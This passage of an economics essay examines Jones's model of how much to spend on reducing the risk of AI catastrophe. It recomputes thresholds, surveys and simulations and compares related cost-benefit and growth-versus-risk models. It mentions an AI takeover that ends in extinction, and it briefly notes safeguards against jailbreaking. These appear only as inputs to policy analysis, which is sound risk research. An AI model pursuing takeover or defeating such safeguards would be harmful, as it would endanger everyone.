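The condition for spending nothing contains the same mistake. If spending a year's GDP removes half of a loss equal to 0.6 years of GDP, the benefit is 0.3 years of GDP. There is no reason to multiply this by T, the ten years over which people pay. Without T, the product is 0.3 instead of 3, and the best budget in the baseline is zero. Of the cases in the table above, only the one that includes a future generation still has a best budget above zero, and that budget falls from 29.5 to 4.9 percent of GDP a year.

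Neither Chevalier nor Lashkari mentions this in their comments. The result of at least 1 percent of GDP a year remains in the abstract of Jones's published chapter, but it doesn't hold under the working paper's baseline assumptions.

The mistake does not affect the simpler calculation with 100,000 dollars a person, which was a maximum for removing the entire risk. It also does not show that a large safety budget would be wasteful, because the baseline is quite pessimistic about how much the first dollars would reduce the risk. On Jones's assumptions, spending 100 billion dollars lowers a 1 percent risk to only 0.9988 percent, a reduction worth about 27 billion dollars to Americans. If the same sum lowered the risk to 0.99 percent, the reduction would be worth about 230 billion. Many people who work on AI safety would probably expect at least that large a reduction from the first 100 billion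 dollars, but there is little evidence on how effective the spending would be.

### Other probabilities in the same equation

With the other inputs at their baseline values, equation (6) turns any probability of extinction into a spending share. The table below also gives this share when the cost of all ten years is included.

| Extinction risk over ten years without spending | Comparable estimate | Spending in Jones's equation, percent of GDP a year | Spending with all ten years' costs |
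|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 percent | Highest figure for the tournament's superforecasters by 2035 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 percent | Jones's figure for Covid-19 | 2.7 | 0 |
| 0.35 percent | Slightly above the Covid-19 figure | 4.4 | 0 |
| 0.5 percent | Median of the 2023 survey, with a constant hazard | 8.3 | 0 |
| 1 percent | Jones's baseline | 15.8 | 0 |
| 2 percent | Highest figure for the expert panel under rapid progress by 2035 | 23.2 | 0 |
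| 5 percent | Median of the 2023 survey, taken as a ten-year risk | 32.6 | 8.3 |
| 10 percent | Hinton's figure for the next decade | 39.5 | 15.8 |

In Jones's equation, the best budget is zero for any risk below 0.236 percent. Including the full cost raises that threshold tenfold, to about 2.4 percent. Every other level of spending also requires ten times the risk, so the best budget for a 5 percent risk is now what it was for a 0.5 percent risk before.

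The lower threshold is close to the Covid-19 figure only by coincidence. It depends on how effective Jones assumes the spending to be, not on the pandemic. His approximate condition for spending nothing puts the threshold at 0.33 percent, just above the pandemic figure instead of just below it. He also describes a risk of 0.5 percent as roughly the Covid-19 level and reports the spending figure of 8.3 percent of GDP for it. Using the 0.3 percent from his abstract gives 2.7 percent of GDP, less than the 4 percent that Americans gave up in the pandemic.

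In Jones's equation, the budget is most sensitive to the probability just above the threshold. Raising the risk from 0.3 to 0.5 percent triples spending, while raising it from 5 to 10 percent adds only about a fifth. The experts' estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, so the budget ranges from zero to more than a third of GDP, even with the same value of life and the same assumptions about how much spending reduces the risk.

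Whether there is a threshold below which no spending is worthwhile depends on the shape of the risk function. In Jones's exponential function, the first dollar has a limited effect, so it isn't worth spending if the risk is small enough. His lower bound of 1.8 percent instead uses a constant elasticity of 0.01. If the elasticity really were constant, the first dollars would be extremely effective, and some spending would be worthwhile however small the risk. A planner who accepted the 0.12 percent that the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration gave for the whole century would then spend a little instead of nothing. No data on AI safety spending show which shape is closer to the truth.

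### What the model needs and what the surveys provide

The probabilities in the table are not quite the ones the model requires, partly because they cover a different period. Growiec and Prettner (2025) note in *The Economics of p(doom)* that people's p(doom) typically refers to extinction within the 21st century. Jones's equation gives spending of 8.3 percent of GDP if the survey median of 5 percent is spread evenly over a century, and 32.6 percent if it is treated as the risk for the coming decade.

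The model also starts from the risk without any spending, which the surveys don't measure. Suppose a respondent agrees with all of Jones's baseline assumptions and expects society to spend the recommended 15.8 percent of GDP. She would put the risk at 0.67 percent, the level that remains after that spending. A planner who entered her answer as the risk without spending would get a budget of 11.5 percent of GDP, about a quarter too low.

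The error is smaller if respondents expect little effort to reduce the risk, and larger if they expect such efforts to remove most of it. The model starts from no spending, so the figure it produces is total spending, including what companies and governments already spend.

Jones's equation also assumes that the catastrophe kills everyone, so for a smaller one the input has to be its expected mortality. For a 3 percent chance of extinction, the equation gives optimal spending of 27.4 percent of GDP. A 3 percent chance of an event that kills one person in ten has an expected mortality of 0.3 percent, and optimal spending falls to 2.7 percent of GDP. If the chance of such an event is 2 percent, expected mortality is 0.2 percent and optimal spending is zero.

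This scaling assumes that the survivors carry on as before, which is optimistic after the death of 800 million people. If they were also poorer for the rest of their lives, the loss would be greater and the budget should be higher, though still far below the budget for an equally likely catastrophe that killed everyone.

Permanent loss of control is harder to convert into a spending figure, because the model doesn't include outcomes in which people survive but their lives are worth less. Lashkari asks about catastrophes that don't end in death, such as mass unemployment from automation, a concentration of economic and political power, or people losing the chance to find fulfilment in work. One could give each a weight between zero and one for the share of a life's value it destroys.

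Suppose a respondent estimates a 5 percent risk for the decade, made up of 1 percent for extinction and 4 percent for disempowerment. If disempowerment destroys none of the value of a life, the correct input is 1 percent. If it destroys half, the input is 1 + 0.5 × 4, or 3 percent, and if it is as bad as death, the input is 5 percent. The corresponding budgets are 15.8, 27.4 and 32.6 percent of GDP in Jones's equation, or 0, 2.7 and 8.3 percent with all ten years' costs included. The surveys that combine the two outcomes in one question don't give a planner enough information to choose among these budgets.

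### Ten million answers and one decision

Jones is uncertain about the right inputs. "I can't tell you exactly what the right number is," he told Gilson, adding that it is far more than anyone spends now. To allow for the uncertainty, Jones runs a Monte Carlo simulation. He draws five inputs at random from the ranges given above, with every value in a range equally likely, solves the model for that set, and repeats this 10 million times.

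| Simulation | Average spending, percent of GDP a year | Draws with zero spending | Draws with at least 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main case, risk between 0 and 2 percent | 8.1 | 33.1 percent | 65.1 percent |
| One future generation counts | 18.4 | 15.0 percent | 84.2 percent |
| Risk between 0 and 10 percent | 20.7 | 12.8 percent | 86.5 percent |

The statement that spending at least 1 percent of GDP is justified in most scenarios comes largely from these runs. In the main case, the best budget is above zero but below 1 percent of GDP in fewer than 2 percent of the draws. It is nearly always either zero or very large, because the best level of spending rises so quickly once the risk passes the threshold. Half a percent of GDP, which a cautious government might choose as a compromise, is almost never the best amount in Jones's simulations.

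The 65.1 percent depends on the ranges Jones chose, which he didn't derive from forecasts, so it is not the probability that such spending is justified. With his range for the risk, nine draws in ten exceed 0.19 percent, the superforecasters' highest figure for the risk by 2035. A planner who trusted the superforecasters would use a much lower range and would find far more draws in which the best level of spending is zero.

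These results also include only one year's cost. When every year's cost is included, the best budget in the main case is zero in roughly 85 percent of draws, and average spending falls from 8.1 percent of GDP to about half a percent.

Even with the right units, the average would not show how much a government should spend. In each draw, the imaginary planner knows the risk, how much of it money can remove and how effective the spending will be. She spends nothing in worlds where money is useless and a great deal where it works well. A real government doesn't know which world it is in, so it has to choose a single amount for all of them, and the best single amount need not equal the average of the planner's choices.

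For the single decision, the planner compares the cost of another dollar with its expected benefit over all the possibilities. If the inputs are independent, as they are in Jones's simulations, and the period is fixed at ten years, the condition becomes

(1 − x)^(−2) = average δ₀ × average φ × average discounted value of life × average of (α × e^(−αx))

In Jones's units, the solution is to spend about 11.9 percent of GDP a year. The average of the best amounts for each possible world, with the same fixed period, is only around 9 percent. The single amount is higher because the planner must spend the same in every world, and the worlds in which a dollar saves many lives weigh more heavily than those in which it is wasted.

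This condition depends only on the averages of the risk, the removable share and the value of life. A planner who considers every risk between 0 and 2 percent equally likely should therefore spend the same as one who is certain that the risk is 1 percent. The answer is 11.9 percent rather than the baseline 15.8 percent because uncertainty about effectiveness doesn't average out in the same way. Spending 15.8 percent is too much both if money achieves almost nothing and if it works so well that a smaller sum would be enough.

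Uncertainty about effectiveness also makes some spending worthwhile at lower risks, because the first dollars might be much more effective than the baseline assumes. This lowers the threshold from 0.24 to 0.17 percent. If all ten years' costs are counted, the threshold is 1.7 percent. In that case, the main case's average risk of 1 percent is still too low to justify any spending, while the range from 0 to 10 percent, which averages 5 percent, justifies spending about 6.4 percent of GDP a year.

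The condition treats an average over possible risks as if it were a known risk, a step Lashkari questions when he raises ambiguity. It also assumes that the planner decides only once. Lashkari points out that information about a likely disaster arrives over time, along with the technology. A government could start with a small budget and expand it if the money proved effective or the danger grew, but neither the condition nor the simulations allow for this.

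### Two related models

Growiec and Prettner ask how much a benevolent planner for all of humanity would pay to avoid an AI takeover that ends in extinction. They find that the planner would pay large amounts even if the risk were low. This supports Jones's view that people should value safety highly. But it measures willingness to pay to avoid the risk, so it corresponds to his $100,000 per person, not to the budget his model produces. It doesn't show whether any programme could deliver the safety at that price. If the risk can't be reduced to zero, their planner may prefer not to develop the technology, an option Jones's model doesn't include.

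A more recent model measures the resources given up for safety in computing power instead of GDP. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) considers an AI company that divides its computing power between research on more capable models, safety research and serving customers. The period of danger lasts 18 months at full speed. A regulator limits how much service customers may lose and tries to minimize the risk within that limit.

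In Gan's baseline, customers give up services equal to 11.5 percent of what they would have received during the 18 months, and more of the safety work happens early. This would lower a full-speed risk of 75 percent to 51 percent, or one of 25 percent to 14 percent. Gan describes these as results for a scenario built from risk judgments, not as estimates of the probability of catastrophe.

Gan's model can't replace Jones's, because it takes the regulator's limit as an input and doesn't determine how much service people should be willing to lose. But it can help decide whether computing power for safety should come from customers or from capability research, and the probability matters little to that choice. Which source loses less service depends mainly on how much customers would gain once the research is finished. In Gan's baseline, taking computing power from customers loses less service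 if they would receive more than 63.5 percent of the computing power afterwards. This threshold is the same whether the risk at full speed is 25 or 75 percent, so two people who disagree that much about the danger could still agree on where the computing power should come from.

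## Mitigation, the value of lives and the benefits of AI as further inputs

The value of a safety programme is the amount by which it lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe, multiplied by the value of the lives it protects. A tenfold error about how well the programme works therefore distorts the estimate as much as a tenfold error about the danger, even though the probability of catastrophe may seem the weakest input in Jones's argument because informed people differ over it by a factor of about 170. If the programme also delays AI, the planner has to subtract whatever people would have gained from having it sooner.

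### How much risk safety measures remove

No data support Jones's assumption that spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk, because nobody has observed how spending affects the chance of an AI catastrophe.

The closest evidence is about biological risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They also said how their estimates would change if large language models, the technology behind chatbots, reached various levels of skill, and if companies and governments took certain precautions.

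| Assumption | Median expert's probability for the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3 percent |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments | 1.5 percent |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25 percent |
| The same, with safeguards in place | 0.4 percent |

The 0.3 percent in the first row is the yearly probability of an event, and its resemblance to Jones's pandemic figure is a coincidence. If the event kills 100,000 people, this probability implies 300 expected deaths a year worldwide.

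In the scenario with safeguards, AI companies keep their most capable models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaking (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions). The major economies also require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. By the median estimates, these measures would remove about two thirds of the risk, and almost nine tenths of the risk that AI had added. In Jones's baseline, spending can remove at most half of the risk.

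The estimated effect of the safeguards is encouraging, but it is hard to turn into a number for his model. The safeguards are rules rather than spending, and part of the burden would fall on people who now use open models. The estimate is also the difference between two forecasts by the same people, so an error in either one distorts it. Most participants have already underestimated the pace of progress. They expected AI to match top virologists on a test only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. That doesn't necessarily put the risk at 1.5 percent a year, because an expert who learns that AI passed the test so early may decide that the test was a poor sign of danger.

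The number of lives that safeguards would save depends on how deadly the epidemics are. If each epidemic kills 100,000 people, safeguards that cut the yearly probability from 1.25 to 0.4 percent prevent 850 expected deaths a year. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* describes a separate model in which AI raises the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist from 0.1 to 0.6 percent. It estimates the harm from this increase at about 10,000 expected deaths a year, or $120 billion, which implies roughly two million deaths per epidemic. At that severity, the same safeguards would prevent twenty times as many expected deaths, or 17,000 a year.

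### A cost-benefit analysis for the United States

The calculation in Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* depends less on the probability of catastrophe than Jones's does. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and they consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together. Their probabilities come mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk over the next hundred years at 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. The chance of at least one of these is 17 percent, or about 1.85 percent a decade under a constant hazard. With fewer than 9 billion people alive, such a catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of humanity, so each American's risk of being killed in one in the next decade is about 1 percent. The risk from AI alone would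 be nearly 0.6 percent, twice Jones's benchmark, if every catastrophe in Ord's 10 percent killed at least 5 billion people.

Shulman and Thornley then list things the US government could pay for, such as prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, a network that looks for new pathogens in wastewater, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect the whole programme to cost less than 400 billion dollars over ten years and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit is

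0.1 percentage points × 5/9 × 330 million people ≈ 181,500 American lives

At 7 million dollars a life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, these lives are worth 1.27 trillion dollars. Shulman and Thornley assume the government pays the full cost at the start and the benefit arrives only after ten years, so they discount the value at 7 percent a year. This reduces it to 646 billion dollars, still well above the cost. They chose these inputs to be cautious. With the inputs they find more reasonable (a reduction of 0.5 points, 11.8 million dollars a life and a discount rate of 3 percent), the benefits are more than twenty times the cost.

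The 1.85 percent risk matters to this calculation only as a limit on how much risk the programme can remove. The programme breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.06 percentage points. Someone who thinks Ord's estimates are ten times too high would put the risk at 0.185 percent, and could still support the programme if they believed it would remove a third of that.

The conclusion depends instead on the reduction of 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining an enormous set of worlds that differ in all the ways we are uncertain about our own. They claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them, which they call a low bar. It may be, but in Jones's baseline, spending 400 billion dollars would lower a risk of 1.85 percent by only 0.009 percentage points. That is less than a tenth of their cautious figure and less than a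 fiftieth of their best estimate. The programmes differ, since Shulman and Thornley's is mostly for defence against pandemics. The gap is still wide, though narrower than the one between sceptical and concerned forecasters, and neither side has measurements to support its number.

Shulman and Thornley itemise 320 billion dollars of spending, about 300 billion of it on pandemic measures. The case for these measures does not depend on speculative forecasts. They cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States 16 trillion dollars. If a pandemic of that size occurs about once a century, lowering the yearly chance from 1 to 0.8 percent is worth 32 billion dollars a year, more than the measures would cost each year.

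The AI part has no such support, but it is much smaller, at no more than 10 billion dollars for the decade. Under the same cautious assumptions, it would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.0015 percentage points, or about 1 in 65,000. Jones's baseline implies that this money would lower the risk by about 0.0001 percentage points if the initial risk is 1 percent, so the budget would fail his test. It would pass if the first few billion dollars were fifteen times as effective as he assumes.

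### Leaving out future generations

The calculation counts only Americans, and about 80 percent of the years of life saved belong to Americans alive today. Without the other 20 percent, the benefit is $517 billion, still more than the cost. Shulman and Thornley emphasize this because the best-known argument for preventing extinction comes from longtermists, people who are particularly concerned with humanity's distant future. Many of them believe it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed.

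Shulman and Thornley object to using this argument to guide government policy because it would justify too much. If the loss is overwhelming, a government should demand extreme sacrifices from living people for tiny reductions in the risk. It might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents could rebuild civilisation. Voters would reject such a government. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis is already a standard tool, and under it people pay roughly what safety is worth to them. Shulman and Thornley think a policy based on it would also reduce the risk almost as much as a longtermist one. If enough citizens care about the distant future to pay for the colonies, the government can add them.

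Whether benefits to people alive today are enough to justify spending on mitigation depends on how effective the spending is. Under Shulman and Thornley's assumptions, they easily are. Under Jones's baseline, with the full ten-year cost included, only his scenario that counted a future generation still justified any spending.

### Current spending and room for more

Most published estimates of spending on AI safety are old. Growiec and Prettner cite about 50 million dollars spent on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, about 400 people working on AI alignment in 2022, and an estimate that 1 to 3 percent of AI publications are about safety. They acknowledge that the number of people has surely grown since. But even if annual spending has grown a hundredfold since 2020, to 5 billion dollars, Jones's minimum of 1 percent of GDP (310 billion dollars) is about sixty times higher.

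It is unclear what that much money would buy. If a safety researcher costs a million dollars a year, including computing power, 310 billion dollars would employ 310,000 of them, nearly 800 times the number in 2022. Training that many people would take years, and in the meantime much of the money would probably go to raising salaries. This is a practical version of Lashkari's complaint that the nature of the investment is unclear. Shulman and Thornley's list partly answers that complaint, but their whole ten-year programme for three kinds of catastrophe costs about as much as Jones's minimum for one year.

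A safety programme could spend much more on computing power than on salaries. Lashkari put US investment in AI at about 1 percent of GDP in mid-2025, roughly the same as Jones's minimum. A programme that bought chips on that scale would compete with AI companies for them and raise the price, at least until manufacturers expanded. According to Gilson, Jones has suggested taxing the chips that AI runs on to fund safety research, which would also slow AI development.

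Lashkari also compares the proposal with climate policy, where he puts the US share of spending on mitigation and prevention at about 0.6 to 1.2 percent. Climate change is easier to predict than AI, and its disasters are more concrete. If a better-understood danger gets about 1 percent, several percent for AI looks high. One can reply that climate spending may be too low, and that what a government spends on one danger is weak evidence of what it should spend on another. The comparison is more useful as evidence of what voters will tolerate.

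### Applying the value of a life to everyone's death

Agencies derive the value of a statistical life from small risks that individuals face, using the extra pay for dangerous jobs, spending on smoke alarms or bicycle helmets, or survey answers. The typical change in risk is around 1 in 10,000. Shulman and Thornley stay fairly close to this size, because their programme lowers each American's risk by about 5.5 in 10,000, which is worth some 3,900 dollars a person at 7 million dollars a life. Jones's calculation with a 1 percent risk applies the same figure to a change a hundred times the typical size.

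This extension must fail once the risk is large enough. At 10 million dollars a life, a person should pay 5 million dollars to avoid a 50 percent chance of death, but hardly anyone has that much. Jones's full model accounts for this by making each dollar more valuable as people have fewer left, but his simple multiplication does not.

Values of life estimated from the labour market may also be too low for extinction, because everyone would die together. A worker who accepts a dangerous job for higher pay expects his family to outlive him and keep the money. Growiec and Prettner argue that people may be readier to accept a risk to their own lives than humanity should be to accept the same risk of extinction, because individuals can leave children behind. They cite work in evolutionary economics which concludes that natural selection should favour more caution towards dangers that threaten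 a whole group at once. The decision to deploy a dangerous AI might also be made by political leaders or heads of AI companies, who Growiec and Prettner think may be unusually willing to take risks.

These doubts could change the value a lot, but the values in actual use vary only moderately. If Shulman and Thornley valued a healthy year of life at $100,000 instead of using the transport figure, their cautious estimate of the programme's benefit would be $412 billion, barely above its cost. At $50,000, an older threshold for medical treatments, the benefit would be about half the cost, although they believe that many of the individual measures would still be worthwhile. At the top of the Department of Transportation's range, $16.5 million per life, the benefit would be about $1.5 trillion. The highest of these benefits is about seven times the lowest, a much smaller spread than for the probability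 or for the effect of spending.

### How much risk faster growth is worth

Jones's 2025 model leaves out the option of slowing AI down. He had examined that option in an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024), where he asked how long people should keep using an AI that makes them richer but might kill everyone.

Each year of use raises consumption by a rate g and carries a risk δ of extinction. After T years, consumption has grown by a factor of e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). Another year is worthwhile as long as

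δ × v < g

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For the average American it is about 6. The left side is the chance of losing everything multiplied by what it is worth, and the right side is the gain in consumption. As people get richer, another increase in consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so v rises until it is time to stop. How soon this happens depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which is the same quantity as θ in the 2025 paper.

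The table shows Jones's results for a risk of 1 percent a year, assuming growth of 10 percent a year. The last two columns apply his condition to a risk of 0.1 percent a year, which is about the same as his 2025 baseline of 1 percent a decade.

| Curvature γ | Years of use at 1 percent a year | Increase in consumption | Total risk accepted | Years of use at 0.1 percent a year | Total risk accepted |
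|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33 percent | 940 | 61 percent |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57 percent | 4 percent | 27 | 2.6 percent |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27 percent | 2 percent | 14 | 1.4 percent |

At a risk of 2 percent a year, it is best not to start at all, whatever the curvature, because 2 percent times 6 is 12 percent, which is more than the 10 percent gain. Jones calls the 1 and 2 percent risks "completely made up" and, according to Stanford GSB (2024), cautions that none of his results are predictions or recommendations.

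The first row differs so much from the others because utility has an upper limit when γ is above 1. With γ = 2, an average American's utility is 6 and can never exceed 7, even with infinite consumption. That person would accept at most a one in seven chance of extinction in exchange for unlimited wealth, if the alternative were today's standard of living forever.

Under the same condition, the risk in Jones's 2025 claim is worth taking if AI adds at least 0.18 percentage points a year to growth. That risk is 0.3 percent over ten years, or 0.03 percent a year, and multiplying the annual figure by 6 gives 0.18 percent. A law that removed the whole risk but slowed growth by more than 0.18 points a year would do more harm than good. Concern about a risk of this size is therefore much more consistent with spending on safety than with stopping AI.

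This result assumes that everybody shares in the growth. Most people might not if AI led to mass unemployment or a concentration of economic power, which are among Lashkari's examples of catastrophes without deaths. The result also depends on income. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only 2.5 years of consumption and would accept a risk of up to 4 percent a year for growth of 10 percent. Someone who consumes twice the average would accept less than 0.8 percent. Rich and poor people could therefore disagree about AI even if they agreed on the probability of catastrophe.

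### If AI also lowers mortality

Jones's results are otherwise cautious when γ is 2 or more, but he finds that people may be willing to accept large existential risks if AI leads to treatments that extend life. Extra consumption matters less and less to someone who already has plenty, but extra years of life don't lose value in this way, and they can be weighed directly against the years of life put at risk.

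Suppose, for example, that a person has 40 years left and values every year equally. If AI gave her 1.7 more years, she could accept a 4 percent chance of immediate death, the same risk that is acceptable in the model at γ = 2 for a 57 percent rise in consumption. If AI doubled her remaining years, she could accept a 50 percent chance. Jones adds that the exception holds even for a planner who gives great weight to the future.

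Growiec and Prettner reply that AI might also create new dangers, for instance by helping to design pathogens. They add that AI probably brings far more risk of extinction than it could remove. They think humanity could expect to last at least a few hundred thousand years if it faced only natural dangers. Nuclear and biological weapons might shorten that by a factor of ten or a hundred, but AI without guarantees of safety would probably reduce it to decades. This second point is about extinction, whereas Jones is thinking of cures for ordinary diseases, and nearly 1 percent of Americans die every year. A better objection is that such cures are speculative too, and that narrower, safer AI systems might find many of them.

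### Why two models tolerate such different risks

Growiec and Prettner consider a gamble in which AI either kills everyone immediately or permanently raises growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year. With a curvature of 1.5, their preferred value, and a discount rate of 3 percent, they find that humanity should take the gamble only if the risk of extinction is below 0.28 percent. (One sentence in their paper gives 0.0028 percent, but their table and discussion support 0.28.) If extinction were certain but came later, it would have to be at least 196 years away for the faster growth to be worth it.

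The 0.28 percent figure is almost the same as Jones's figure for the pandemic only by coincidence, so the two papers together do not show that AI is barely worth building if it is as dangerous as Covid-19 was. The 0.28 percent figure depends on an unusually high value of life. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of a subsistence level, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. With a curvature of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's paper. The last column of the table uses Jones's value and leaves the rest of Growiec and Prettner's calculation unchanged.

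| Curvature | Highest tolerable risk, Growiec and Prettner | Highest tolerable risk if a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certain extinction | Anything short of certain extinction |
| 1 | 45 percent | 59 percent |
| 1.5 | 0.28 percent | 16 percent |
| 2 | 0.001 percent | 8 percent |

With the value of life that US agencies use, humanity should accept a risk more than fifty times as high as the one Growiec and Prettner report for their preferred case. Their conclusion that AI has to be almost completely safe then no longer follows, although someone who thinks labour-market figures greatly understate how bad extinction would be could defend a value closer to theirs.

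The curvature is uncertain too. Growiec and Prettner say that most studies of individual behaviour put it above 1. Lashkari instead works it out from the way the value of a statistical life changes with income. In models like Jones's,

income elasticity of the value of life = γ + 1/v

The elasticity is the percentage by which the value of life rises when income rises by 1 percent. It is roughly 0.5 to 1 in the studies he cites. With v at about 6, this implies a γ between 0.3 and 0.8, which is below any value in Jones's table.

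At a curvature of 0.7, Growiec and Prettner's planner would accept a 99 percent chance of extinction for the remaining chance of endless 30 percent growth. Hardly anyone would agree to that, which suggests that the formula is unreliable for levels of wealth so far beyond experience. It may still be reasonable for a 50 percent increase in consumption, but we can't infer from people's choices about wages and helmets how they would value a world a million times richer.

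### Paying for safety and slowing AI down

Lashkari treats Jones's two papers as versions of one problem, in which society chooses an action that affects both the chance of a catastrophe and how well people live if there isn't one. The action is how intensively to use AI in the earlier paper and how much to invest in safety in the later one. Most of the safety proposals Lashkari looked at would also affect AI development, so a government often chooses both at once. The rules in the biological-risk study are an example, because keeping models proprietary makes misuse harder but also takes useful tools away from people who would have built on them.

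The condition from *The A.I. Dilemma* gives a rough way to include this cost. A measure that lowers extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points over a decade lowers it by 0.01 points a year, which is worth 0.06 points of annual growth. If the measure slows annual growth by 0.1 points, it isn't worthwhile even if the government spends nothing on it, but if it slows growth by only 0.01 points, the lost growth offsets just a sixth of the benefit.

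But this treats lost growth as permanent, while a pause may only postpone it. People lose one year of the benefits if AI is delayed by a year, and they can catch up afterwards if researchers have used the time to make AI safer. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, a post that builds on Jones's model, examines how long such a pause should be. In August 2025, its author reported an error in the code for these results and published a corrected version, in which a pause is best for some input values.

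Lashkari also asks whether companies' own choices are inefficient and, if so, why. Jones says in his interview with Gilson that AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. A company that slows down alone gives up its position without removing the danger, because its rivals carry on. It may also believe that it is more careful than they are. Jones suggests international agreements and institutions like those for nuclear weapons, but acknowledges that AI may be harder to contain because many more people could have access to it.

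## Making decisions when the experts disagree

A government has to set its budget while the sceptics and the concerned specialists still disagree. It can merge their estimates into one probability or look for a decision that makes sense whichever camp is right.

### Averaging the estimates

In the adversarial collaboration, the concerned participants gave a 20 percent chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 and the sceptics gave 0.12 percent. The ordinary average is about 10 percent. The geometric mean of the odds, which Samotsvety used for its forecasts, gives a probability of 1.7 percent (the odds are 0.25 and 0.0012, and the square root of their product is 0.0173).

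The choice matters for Jones's claim. Under a constant hazard, the two camps' figures become 2.8 and 0.015 percent for a decade. Their ordinary average is 1.4 percent, well above the pandemic benchmark of 0.3 percent, but their geometric mean is only 0.2 percent. (Both figures include catastrophes that people might survive, so the expected mortality is lower.)

The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for using the ordinary average. If one camp is right and a planner has no idea which, her probability of a catastrophe is half of one camp's figure plus half of the other's. This is also the number that a cost-benefit analysis needs.

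She doesn't have to trust both camps equally. If she gives the concerned camp a chance w of being right, her risk for the decade is

w × 2.8 percent + (1 − w) × 0.015 percent

The risk reaches 0.3 percent when w is about 10 percent. So even if she thinks the sceptics are nine times as likely to be right, her estimate is about as large as Jones's pandemic figure.

The geometric mean also has a technical flaw, because its results depend on how finely the organisers divide a question. Suppose one expert gives extinction a 10 percent chance and permanent disempowerment 0.1 percent, while another gives the reverse. Both put the combined risk at 10.1 percent, so any sensible rule should return that figure. But if the organisers pool each outcome separately, the geometric mean is about 1 percent for each, or 2 percent in total. The ordinary average gives a total of 10.1 percent whether they pool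 the outcomes separately or together.

The best argument for geometric pooling is that it can give the same answer as a Bayesian planner who treats each expert's opinion as evidence. *Support for Geometric Pooling* (Baccelli and Stewart, 2023) shows that this is possible when the experts start from a common prior (the probability they held before seeing any evidence). Under standard assumptions, ordinary averaging can't do this except in trivial cases. A commenter on the forum post makes a similar point with a simulation in which all the experts watch the same stream of evidence, but each stops at a random moment. The more extreme forecasts tend to come from those who watched longest, and the geometric mean does better because it gives extreme forecasts more influence.

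Neither argument fits the AI dispute well. The two camps started from very different assumptions, so they had no common prior. The simulation would apply if the sceptics had reached 0.12 percent by seeing evidence the specialists had missed, but that is hard to believe after eight weeks of discussion.

Other commenters cite results from the forecasting platform Metaculus, where medians and geometric means have been more accurate than ordinary averages on yes-or-no questions. That is evidence about questions whose answers become known, but few of those questions resemble a one-off catastrophe on which informed people's estimates differ by a factor of 170.

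Ordinary averaging can also go badly wrong. One commenter imagines ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery. Nine say 1 in 100 million and one says 1 in 10, so the average is about 1 in 100 and the tickets look like a bargain. Anyone who understands lotteries would throw out the tenth answer. The geometric mean can err in the opposite direction, because one overconfident optimist can greatly lower the estimated risk. If nine people put a risk at 10 percent and a tenth says one in a trillion, the geometric mean falls to 0.9 percent while the ordinary average stays at 9 percent.

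Both rules can also fail when experts have independent evidence. Suppose a risk looks like 50 percent at first, and two such experts each lower it to 25 percent. Each expert's evidence is three to one against the risk. Combined, the evidence is nine to one against, so the planner should put the risk at 10 percent, which is lower than either expert's estimate. AI forecasters share most of their evidence, so this correction would be much smaller for them, but nobody knows how small.

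Survey reports often use the median because outliers have little effect on it, but it is a poor input for a budget. If twelve of 23 people say 0.12 percent and the rest say 20 percent, the median is 0.12 percent. If one of the twelve switches to 20 percent, the median jumps to 20 percent. But if the eleven worried people instead raised their estimates from 20 to 60 percent, the median would not move, even though expected deaths would almost triple, because nearly all of the expected loss comes from the high estimates.

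I think a planner who has to use one number should take a weighted arithmetic mean of the experts' estimates and state the weights openly. The case for that number then depends mostly on the weights, so an objective way of choosing them would help.

### Weighting experts by their performance

The best-known method is the mathematician Roger Cooke's classical model. Experts answer the questions of interest and a set of seed questions, usually ten or more, whose answers the analyst knows but the experts don't. For each quantity, an expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. If she is well calibrated, about 5 percent of the true answers will fall below her lowest figure, 45 percent in each of the two middle ranges, and 5 percent above her highest.

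The calibration score measures how far the results depart from this pattern. With N seed questions, let s be the share of true answers that fell in each range and p the share that should have. The analyst computes

2N × Σ s × ln(s / p)

and looks up the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a value at least this large by chance, using a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. That probability is the score. A separate information score rewards narrow ranges, because someone who says that everything lies between zero and a billion will rarely be wrong but is no help. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if her calibration falls below a cutoff.

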